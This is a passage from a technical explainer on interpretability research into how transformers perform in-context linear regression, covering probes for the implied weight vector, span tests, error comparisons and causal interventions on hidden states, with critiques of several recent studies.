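Even accurate predictors can easily have very similar errors. With n < 20 examples, every good method misses the part of w that the examples leave undetermined, which adds 20 − n to the expected squared error, or 190 over a whole prompt. If two methods also had unrelated departures from least squares, each with a mean square of 0.1 per prediction, or 4 in total, their errors would still have a cosine similarity of about 190/194 = 0.98. Low scores are more informative. The transformer's similarity with online gradient descent was only 0.81, while that of an LSTM, an older type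 of network that reads its input in order, was 0.95.

### The span test

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the induced weights lie in the span of the example inputs, that is, whether some combination a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ equals them. They found the closest such combination and measured the difference. Even with fewer examples than coordinates, the induced weights were close to the span.

Newton's iteration predicts this, but so does any method whose weights have the form

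β₀Xᵀy + β₁SXᵀy + β₂S²Xᵀy + …, where S = XᵀX.

The moment vector Xᵀy is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, so it lies in their span. Multiplying any vector by S also gives a combination of the inputs, so every later term lies in the span too. Gradient descent from zero, ridge regression and least squares all pass the test, and so does a network that computes only the moment vector.

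A predictor can pass this test without doing regression. A nearest-neighbour method, which averages the labels of the inputs closest to the query, uses only distances. Reversing the component of the query outside the span of the example inputs leaves its distance to every example unchanged, so the prediction doesn't change either. The original and reversed queries are equally likely under a standard normal distribution, so the linear fit gives no weight to directions outside the span. The same holds for any predictor whose output stays the same when all the inputs are rotated or reflected together.

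A network that always answered with one memorized vector would usually fail the test when n is well below d, because on average a fraction 1 − n/d of a random vector's squared length lies outside the span. A network that multiplied the moment vector by a fixed matrix could also fail. After the first example in the two-example prompt, the moment vector is (1, 1). Dividing its first coordinate by 9 gives (0.11, 1), which lies outside the span because it is not a multiple of (1, 1). Once n reaches d, the inputs normally span the whole space, so every method passes.

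### Does the probe share the network's errors?

Hagiwara's July study of one-coordinate regression shows that a curve can be close to the least-squares line without matching the network's predictions. Hagiwara kept 50 examples fixed, queried the network at 100 points and plotted its predictions, which lay close to the least-squares line. Setting all but one of the output weights to zero gave another curve close to that line, but it did not match the network's full output, so the one remaining weight did not account for everything the network predicted.

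A stricter comparison looks at the differences from least squares:

1. For each test prompt, compute the least-squares weights, the weights decoded at yₙ and the induced weights.
2. Subtract the least-squares weights from the decoded weights to get the probe's error, and from the induced weights to get the network's departure.
3. Among prompts with the same number of examples, measure how much of the variance in the network's departure the probe's error explains.

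Suppose each coordinate of the least-squares weights has variance 1, and the network's departures have variance 0.04 and are unrelated to those weights. Three hidden states would then give these results:

| The hidden state holds | Probe's R² for the least-squares weights | Share of the departures that the probe's errors explain | Share explained by the hidden state and the least-squares weights together |
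|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own estimate | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |
| The least-squares weights plus unrelated noise of variance 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Both the network's own estimate and the exact least-squares weights | 1 | The probe makes no errors | 1 |

Comparing the errors in the decoded weights with those in the weights implied by the predictions can distinguish a hidden state that holds the network's own estimate from one with unrelated noise, which R² cannot do. The probe with the highest R² does not help explain why the network is wrong. It was trained to find the exact answer, and it decodes a copy of that answer rather than the estimate behind the predictions.

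The last column detects this case. It comes from conditional probing, with the departures as the target and the least-squares weights as the baseline. Without that baseline, a probe for the departures has an R² of only 0.04 if the hidden state holds just the network's own estimate, because the probe cannot separate the departure from the rest of the estimate.

The network has to depart from least squares in ways that vary between prompts. If its weights were always 10% too short, a probe could multiply them by 10/9 and remove the error. Two kinds of prompt look promising:

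- **About as many examples as coordinates.** Fu and colleagues found that the last layer's induced weights became less similar to the least-squares weights near n = d, but not to the weights from Newton's iteration. They suggest that least squares has a more pronounced double descent, a peak in error near n = d. But there was no noise in these prompts, and the error of least squares then falls steadily to zero at n = d. A likelier cause is that XᵀX is nearly singular there, so a method that only approximates its inverse falls short in the directions where the inputs vary least.
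- **Noisy labels.** For every noise level that Akyürek and colleagues tried, the network's predictions were closest to ridge regression with the best possible λ. A probe trained on the least-squares weights would then be looking for a vector that the network has no reason to compute.

Near n = d, a nonlinear probe that did the regression itself would probably make errors in the same directions as the network. The decoded weights could then agree with the weights implied by the predictions even if the probe hadn't read them from the network. A researcher can check for this by finding the ridge solution or Newton iterate that best matches the network's predictions, then testing whether the decoded weights explain the remaining difference between its predictions and the network's.

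Akyürek and colleagues measured both kinds of weights, but on problems of different sizes, and did not compare them. Fu and colleagues computed induced weights at every layer but did not fit a probe for the weight vector. The networks in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* would be good for trying the procedure because they output their weight estimate, which a researcher could compare with the decoded one without any queries.

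### Tests on language models' errors

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) made a similar comparison for addition. They collected 800 sums of two three-digit numbers, half of which the language model Gemma 2 2B got wrong. They trained separate probes for the first digit of the model's answer and the first digit of the correct answer. In the last layers, both kinds of probe were more than 90% accurate. Since the model got half the sums wrong, the probe for the correct digit must have been right on at least about 80% of those. Disagreement between the two probes predicted the model's mistakes with about 90% accuracy. In regression, the counterparts would be one probe for the least-squares weights and another for the induced weights.

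Sun and colleagues also checked whether the probes, rather than the model, were adding the numbers. At layer 5, nonlinear probes decoded the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the answer did well only in deeper layers. This makes it less likely that the probes were doing the addition. However, each probe was trained on only 560 sums, and later layers may store the digits in a form that is easier to add.

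In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of cases where a model had answered incorrectly. The paper takes this as evidence that the information is "present but not used".

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample to that inference. Suppose the correct answer Z is 1 or 2, and a model's final hidden state holds Z exactly. The model gives answer 1 a score of 0 and answer 2 a score of Z − 3, so it always picks answer 1 and is wrong whenever Z is 2. A probe on the hidden state gets all of these cases right. But the score for answer 2 also reveals Z, so the output has lost no information about Z, and the model is wrong only because it sets its scores badly.

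They tested for such a loss in the language model Pythia-1.4B, which had to recall which item in its prompt went with which name. On 193 errors the model made late in training, a decoder fitted to the final hidden state was 14% accurate, and one fitted to the output scores was 18% accurate. They detected no advantage for the hidden state, although 20 training examples per answer may be too few to show one.

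The same problem arises in regression if a network always predicts half the least-squares answer. A probe could recover the least-squares weights perfectly while every prediction was wrong, but doubling the predictions would correct them. Before concluding that the hidden state holds a better answer than the network outputs, a researcher should fit a linear regression from the induced weights to the least-squares weights and compare its R² with the probe's. In the table above, this regression has an R² of 0.96 in every row, and the probe's is higher only when the hidden state also holds the exact solution.

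## Changing the hidden states to test whether the weights are used

Even if the weights a probe decodes match the network's predictions closely, the network may not use them. They could be a by-product of the calculation, or a copy that later layers ignore. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change a hidden state while the network is running and observe how the output changes. For in-context linear regression, the steps are:

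1. Run the network on a prompt and decode the weights w from a hidden state.
2. Choose different weights w' and edit the hidden state so that it encodes w'.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and check whether the prediction changes from w·x to w'·x.

In the earlier two-example prompt, w = (2, −1) and the correct prediction for the query (3, 1) is 5. If the edit sets the weights to (1, 1), the prediction should become 4. A single query is weak evidence, because the weights (0, 4) would also give 4. With many queries, the researcher can compute the induced weights after the edit and compare them with w'.

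In regression, unlike in most language tasks, the researcher can write the exact prompt that the edit is meant to imitate. Keeping the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 1) but changing the labels to 2 and 1 gives a prompt whose weights are (1, 1). Running the network on this prompt shows the hidden state it normally produces for w'.

### Edits that look the same to the probe

Many edits to a hidden state make a probe output w', and their side effects can differ. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, w + u and u, where w is a one-coordinate weight and u is an unrelated quantity with mean zero that the network also needs. A linear probe recovers w by subtracting the second number from the first. A reverse probe, which predicts the hidden state from w, gives (w, 0).

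Let w = 2 and u = 1, so the hidden state is (3, 1), and let the new weight be 0.5:

| Edit | New hidden state | Decoded w | Decoded u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the probe read 0.5 | (2.25, 1.75) | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Add the difference between the reverse probe's predictions for 0.5 and 2 | (1.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Replace the state with the reverse probe's prediction for 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

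Only the second edit leaves u unchanged. If the network's prediction depends on u, the other two edits could fail even though the network uses w. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) applies the second kind of edit to a network that keeps a running count. Its regression also includes other quantities that vary with the count, so that their effects are not attributed to the count. According to the paper, the edit may still not change the count cleanly or by exactly the intended amount.

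### What a failed intervention can mean

The edit may have used the wrong direction. An unpenalized probe, for example, can decode accurately from directions that hardly affect the output.

The network may also hold other copies of w. In a prompt with 40 noiseless examples and four coordinates, the 37 label positions from y₄ onwards could each hold a copy. If a later layer averages them and the researcher edits only one, the prediction moves 1/37 of the way to w'·x, or about 3%. Even if the researcher edits every copy in one layer, a later layer may recompute w from the examples, or an earlier layer may already have used it.

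It is also possible that no single position holds w. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied linear transformers on regression prompts with an extra separator token between each input and its label. It showed that training can lead to a solution in which each separator holds a weighted sum of the inputs and a sum of the labels with the same weights, which amounts to one new example. In the two-example prompt, subtracting the second example from the first gives the input (1, 0) with label 2. The shortest weight vector that fits this example is (2, 0), which predicts 6 for the query (3, 1) instead of 5. The separators hold different sums, so together they can determine w, but editing one would change only part of the evidence for w.

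Finally, the edit may create a state that never occurs on real prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an edited state divergent if it lies outside the range of natural states for the intended class. Such a state can be harmless, but it can also activate what the paper calls hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. In regression, comparing the edited state with the one from the rewritten prompt would show how far the edited state is from a natural one.

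### Twenty-five small networks

In 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues tried this kind of intervention on the simplest version of the task, where each input is a single number and y = wx, without noise. They generated 5,000 series of 65 points, with inputs and weights between −0.75 and 0.75. They trained 25 transformers, one for each combination of one to five layers and a hidden size of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each transformer had one attention head per layer and no layer normalization.

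To allow for networks that store log w or some other function of w, the researchers designed the Taylor probe, which looks for a polynomial

f(w) = a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₖwᵏ

that a linear map can recover from the hidden state. It chooses the polynomial and the linear map together, to make their outputs correlate as strongly as possible. It applies only a linear map to the hidden state, so it can't do part of the regression itself, as a nonlinear probe can. The nonlinear part acts on w, which the researcher already knows.

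Polynomials above degree 2 added little, and the researchers concluded that their networks encoded w linearly, quadratically or not at all. This result is also some evidence against a logarithmic encoding. If a network stored log|w| and w was uniformly distributed, a degree-2 polynomial could explain 56% of the variance in log|w| and a degree-4 polynomial 72%, so the higher degrees should have helped.

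Three networks, including one with two layers and a hidden size of 8, showed some evidence of a quadratic code for the weight w. This is a strange way to store a weight, because w² is the same for 0.5 and −0.5, so a network that held only w² would have to get the sign from somewhere else.

Encoding improved abruptly with network size. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a larger network is more likely to start with a useful representation. But a linear probe could also fit better simply because it has 32 inputs from the hidden state instead of 2. The paper does not report the same probes on untrained networks, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

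They then fitted reverse probes from w and w² to the hidden states, and used them to replace the hidden states with the ones predicted for w' = 0.5. To see what weight the network now used, they divided its prediction by the input. The results for the 25 networks were:

| Result of setting w' = 0.5 | Networks |
|---|---|
| Success | 4 |
| Partial success, linear | 3 |
| Partial success, nonlinear | 2 |
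| Failure | 16 |

In networks with a quadratic code, the outputs showed weights of both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the edit had set w² to 0.25 and left the sign undetermined. A general disruption of the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the pattern is good evidence that the later layers used the quadratic code.

The 16 failures are harder to interpret. Some of these networks probably never encoded w. Others may have used w but failed because the replacement also erased other information they needed. For instance, if an edited state also held the current input, the network could no longer multiply w' by it.

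### Does "if and only if" hold?

Kantamneni and colleagues turned these tests into four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a method, given a quantity that the method computes along the way:

1. If the network uses the method, its hidden states should encode the quantity.
2. If the network uses the method, it should perform better when it encodes the quantity better.
3. The quantity should explain almost all of the variance of some hidden state if and only if the network uses the method.
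4. Changing the quantity in the hidden states should change the output predictably if and only if the network uses the method.

They call the first two criteria correlational, the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong causal evidence.

The best of the five networks examined closely met the second criterion. As the prompt got longer, its prediction error and the error in decoding w fell together. But both errors would also fall in a network that accumulated information about the examples, whether or not it predicted from w.

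The third criterion can give a low score when the network uses w and a high score when it doesn't. In these experiments, inputs and weights have the same range, so if a hidden state held w in one number and the current input in another, w would explain only half of its variance, even if the next layer multiplied the two. W could also explain all the variance of a hidden state that no later layer uses. High reverse predictivity makes random mixing a less likely explanation, but it is not causal evidence, because measuring it doesn't involve changing anything in the network.

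The fourth criterion is much stronger, but "if and only if" is still too strict. As shown above, an intervention can fail on a network that uses w. It can also succeed on a network that never computed the quantity in question. For example, a network could store only the moment vector divided by n + d + 1 and multiply it by the query. With noiseless labels and standard normal inputs, the best linear probe for the least-squares weights returns this stored vector, and it scores well on long prompts. If the researcher replaces the vector with w', the output becomes exactly w'·x, so the intervention succeeds even though the network never computed the least-squares weights.

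The experiment would show that later layers multiply the stored vector by the query, but not how earlier layers produced that vector. It therefore could not distinguish a single gradient step from Newton's iteration. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to intervene in earlier layers, on quantities that only one of the algorithms uses.

An intervention can also succeed by acting through a hidden pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in pretrained language models. They were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before, and Liu knew which interventions depended on them. Distributed Alignment Search, which chooses directions for their effect on the output, tended to find them. In one set of tests on a gender task, the planted pathways dominated 81% to 100% of its successful interventions.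 The method usually succeeded even when Liu prevented it from using the directions that the model relied on.

Edits made with a reverse probe are less likely to act through hidden pathways, because the probe isn't fitted to change the output, but they can still activate one by accident. Liu's test for this is to hold the units downstream of the edit at values typical of natural runs with the same output, and measure how much of the effect disappears.

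### Three methods in one oscillator

Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiment shows why the criteria need a quantity that belongs to only one method. They trained networks of the same 25 sizes to predict the motion of a mass on a spring. Each prompt lists positions and velocities at equal time intervals, and the network predicts the next pair. If ω is the spring's frequency and Δt the time interval, the exact rule is

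next state = e^(AΔt) × current state, where A = [ 0, 1 ; −ω², 0 ].

The researchers considered three methods. The first multiplies the current state by the matrix exponential e^(AΔt). The second, a Taylor expansion, approximates that matrix with the first few terms of I + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + …. The third, a linear multistep method, combines several past states using AΔt. The quantities to probe for were therefore e^(AΔt) for the first method, a power of AΔt for the second (they chose (AΔt)³), and AΔt for the third.

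| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest R² of a linear probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Highest reverse R² | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the hidden state was replaced | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

A researcher who had tested only the Taylor expansion could have concluded that the networks used it. Its quantity could be decoded, and networks that encoded it better usually predicted better. The interventions also worked to some extent. For the last row, the researchers used the reverse probe to predict a hidden state from the correct value of each quantity, replaced the original hidden state with that prediction, and checked whether the network could still predict the motion. With the Taylor quantity, 11 of the 25 networks did better than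 always guessing the average.

The matrix exponential did best on every test, and interventions based on it left errors about ten times smaller than the others did. Kantamneni and colleagues also changed Δt inside the hidden states. Predictions followed the new value most reliably when the researchers used the matrix exponential.

They then tested whether the other two quantities could be by-products of the matrix exponential. They generated artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone and repeated the probes and reverse probes. The scores for the other two methods were close to those from the real networks, so a network that used only the matrix exponential could have produced those scores. This is likely because e^(AΔt) is a sum of powers of AΔt.

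For regression, the moment-vector baseline described earlier provides the same check.

The by-product check still compares only the methods on the researchers' list. When they added friction to the spring, the highest reverse R² fell to between 0.11 and 0.16 for each of the three methods. Together, the three quantities explained less than a quarter of the hidden states' variance. The researchers suggest that these networks may have used a method that wasn't on the list.

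### Separate subspaces for memorized and new weights

The networks in these experiments inferred a single number. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong intervened on a network that infers a weight vector. Their regression task is six-dimensional, and its label noise has a variance of 0.25. The transformer has 16 layers and hidden states of 128 numbers, and each prompt contains 64 examples.

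The researchers first trained a network on only three weight vectors, w₁, w₂ and w₃. For each one, they averaged the hidden states late in the prompt and subtracted the overall average to get a "task vector". The three task vectors span a plane. They replaced the part of the hidden state in this plane with a random mixture of the task vectors, such as 50% of the first, 30% of the second and 20% of the third, and left the rest unchanged. The output should then be the same mixture of the three predictions, 0.5w₁·x + 0.3w₂·x + 0.2w₃·x.

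The root-mean-square difference from this target was 2.8 without the edit and 1.1 with it, so the edit removed roughly 85% of the squared difference. The network therefore uses its position in the plane to make its predictions. But the edits could reach only mixtures of three memorized vectors, which form a triangle in a six-dimensional space of weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could use an arbitrary w' in the same way.

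The main experiment uses networks that also have to handle new weights. Three "major" weight vectors supplied 90% of the training prompts, and a pool of up to 1,024 "minor" ones supplied the other 10%. With a large pool, each minor vector appears too rarely for the network to memorize, so the network has to learn to infer weights from the examples.

Yan and colleagues then weakened two parts of the hidden state. One was the plane spanned by the three major task vectors. The other was a pair of directions outside that plane, which they found by searching for the edit that most damaged predictions on minor weight vectors. The search excluded most of the directions that encode the current input, since removing those would harm any prediction, and it used no prompts with the major vectors.

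They measured the damage as a share of the accuracy that the network gains from the examples in the prompt, so 100% means that the examples no longer help. The averages for layers 9 to 12 were:

| Part of the hidden state | Damage on memorized weights | Damage on new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plane of the three task vectors | 83.6% | −1.0% |
| Two directions outside the plane | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Editing two random directions outside the plane caused only 1.9% damage. Each edit harmed one kind of prediction and hardly affected the other, so the network appears to use largely separate parts of its hidden state to recognize memorized weights and to infer new ones.

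The exact percentages are less certain. For the edit to the two directions, the paper's appendix reports damage of about 130% to 175% on new weights and 5% to 15% on memorized ones at layers 9 to 12. Values in those ranges can't average 85.4% and 3.0%, so the two results must come from different runs or different calculations. Yan and colleagues repeated two of their other experiments with new random seeds and the layers fixed in advance, but they didn't repeat the regression experiment. Both results show much more damage on new weights than on memorized ones, and that finding is more reliable than either estimate of the difference.

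Yan and colleagues also subtracted each component twice, which reverses its sign rather than just removing it. Suppose the two directions carried a fraction f of the prediction and later layers simply passed it on. Subtracting that part once would cause damage of f², and subtracting it twice would cause damage of 4f². Damage of 85% would then mean that the two directions carry a little under half of the prediction, and that subtracting them once would cause damage of only about 21%.

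Reversal may also create unnatural states. The three task vectors add up to zero, so the reverse of the first equals the sum of the other two. That sum lies outside the triangle of mixtures the network normally uses. Part of the 83.6% could therefore come from the unfamiliar state rather than from losing information about the task.

### The important directions follow the prediction score

Yan and colleagues next looked at what the two directions contain. At each input token, they fitted ridge weights ŵ to the examples so far and computed the prediction score x·ŵ for the current input x. They then used linear regression to predict the hidden state's components along the two directions from ŵ, x·ŵ, x and the squared length of x.

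In the first four layers, the components mostly followed the input and its squared length. From layer 5 on, the prediction score was the best predictor, with an R² of 0.76 at layer 9 and 0.83 at layer 12. The weight estimate ŵ contributed almost nothing at any layer. All the quantities together reached an R² of 0.93 at layer 12.

To check whether this explained the damage, the researchers repeated the edit using only the part of the two directions that these quantities could predict. The damage was nearly the same at every layer except layer 4, where it fell from about 182% to 12%. At that layer, the network was switching from input information to the score.

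This is the most direct evidence so far on which quantity affects predictions for new weights, and it favours the single number x·w over the vector w. A probe for w along these directions would fail even though the network infers new weights well. The result is consistent with the gradient-descent construction that updates labels without storing w, and also with a network that forms w at one position and passes only x·w to another.

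The near-zero result for ŵ is less informative than it looks because it partly follows from the result for the score. Inputs are as likely to be positive as negative, so x·ŵ is uncorrelated with ŵ. The score explains 83% of the variance at layer 12, so ŵ can explain at most the remaining 17%.

The search was also likely to find the score rather than the weight vector w, because it looked for only two directions and a six-coordinate w needs six. Suppose a network held w in six separate directions and the finished score in a seventh, and that either w or the score alone controlled the output. Reversing the score would cause damage of 400%, while reversing two coordinates of w would cause only 4 × 2/6, or 133%. A search for the most damaging two directions would therefore find the score first, even in a network that computed the score from w.

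The researchers also read the hidden states only at input tokens, where the network predicts the next label, but w could just as naturally be stored at the label tokens. Attention scores are dot products, so attention can multiply a vector at one token by a vector at another. In a linear attention layer, an input token could therefore obtain x·w from a label token that holds w, even if w never appears in the input token's own hidden state. The search would have missed that copy of w, along with any part of w in the directions it excluded.

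A more direct test would fit a six-dimensional probe at the label tokens and change the decoded weights there, before the score appears at the next input. Transplanting whole hidden states from a rewritten prompt would not be enough, because they would carry all the network's information about the new labels, and the prediction would change under almost any algorithm.

### Decodable but unused, and used but hard to decode

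The gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output also appears in networks other than the base-conversion transformers of Darade and Thorat.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

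Removing the features that ranked highly in both lists changed the model's answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's output.

A hidden state can also affect a network's answer even when linear probes recover the relevant information poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count objects. They took the hidden state at one object's position in a picture of two objects and transplanted it to that object's position in a picture containing only that object. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, even though both positions showed the same object. Linear probes at those positions recovered the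 count poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered it with more than 90% accuracy, but transplanting the states no longer changed the answer.

The probes may have scored poorly in the middle layers partly because each had only 750 training images for hidden states of 768 numbers. Limited data doesn't explain the final-layer result, since the probes there succeeded and the transplants still had no effect. By that layer, the network had probably already moved the count to the token from which it reads its answer.

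In a regression transformer, the weights could similarly become easiest to decode from the label positions after the layers where later inputs attend to them. Intervening only at the layer with the highest R² would then fail to change the predictions, even if the network had used the weights a few layers earlier.
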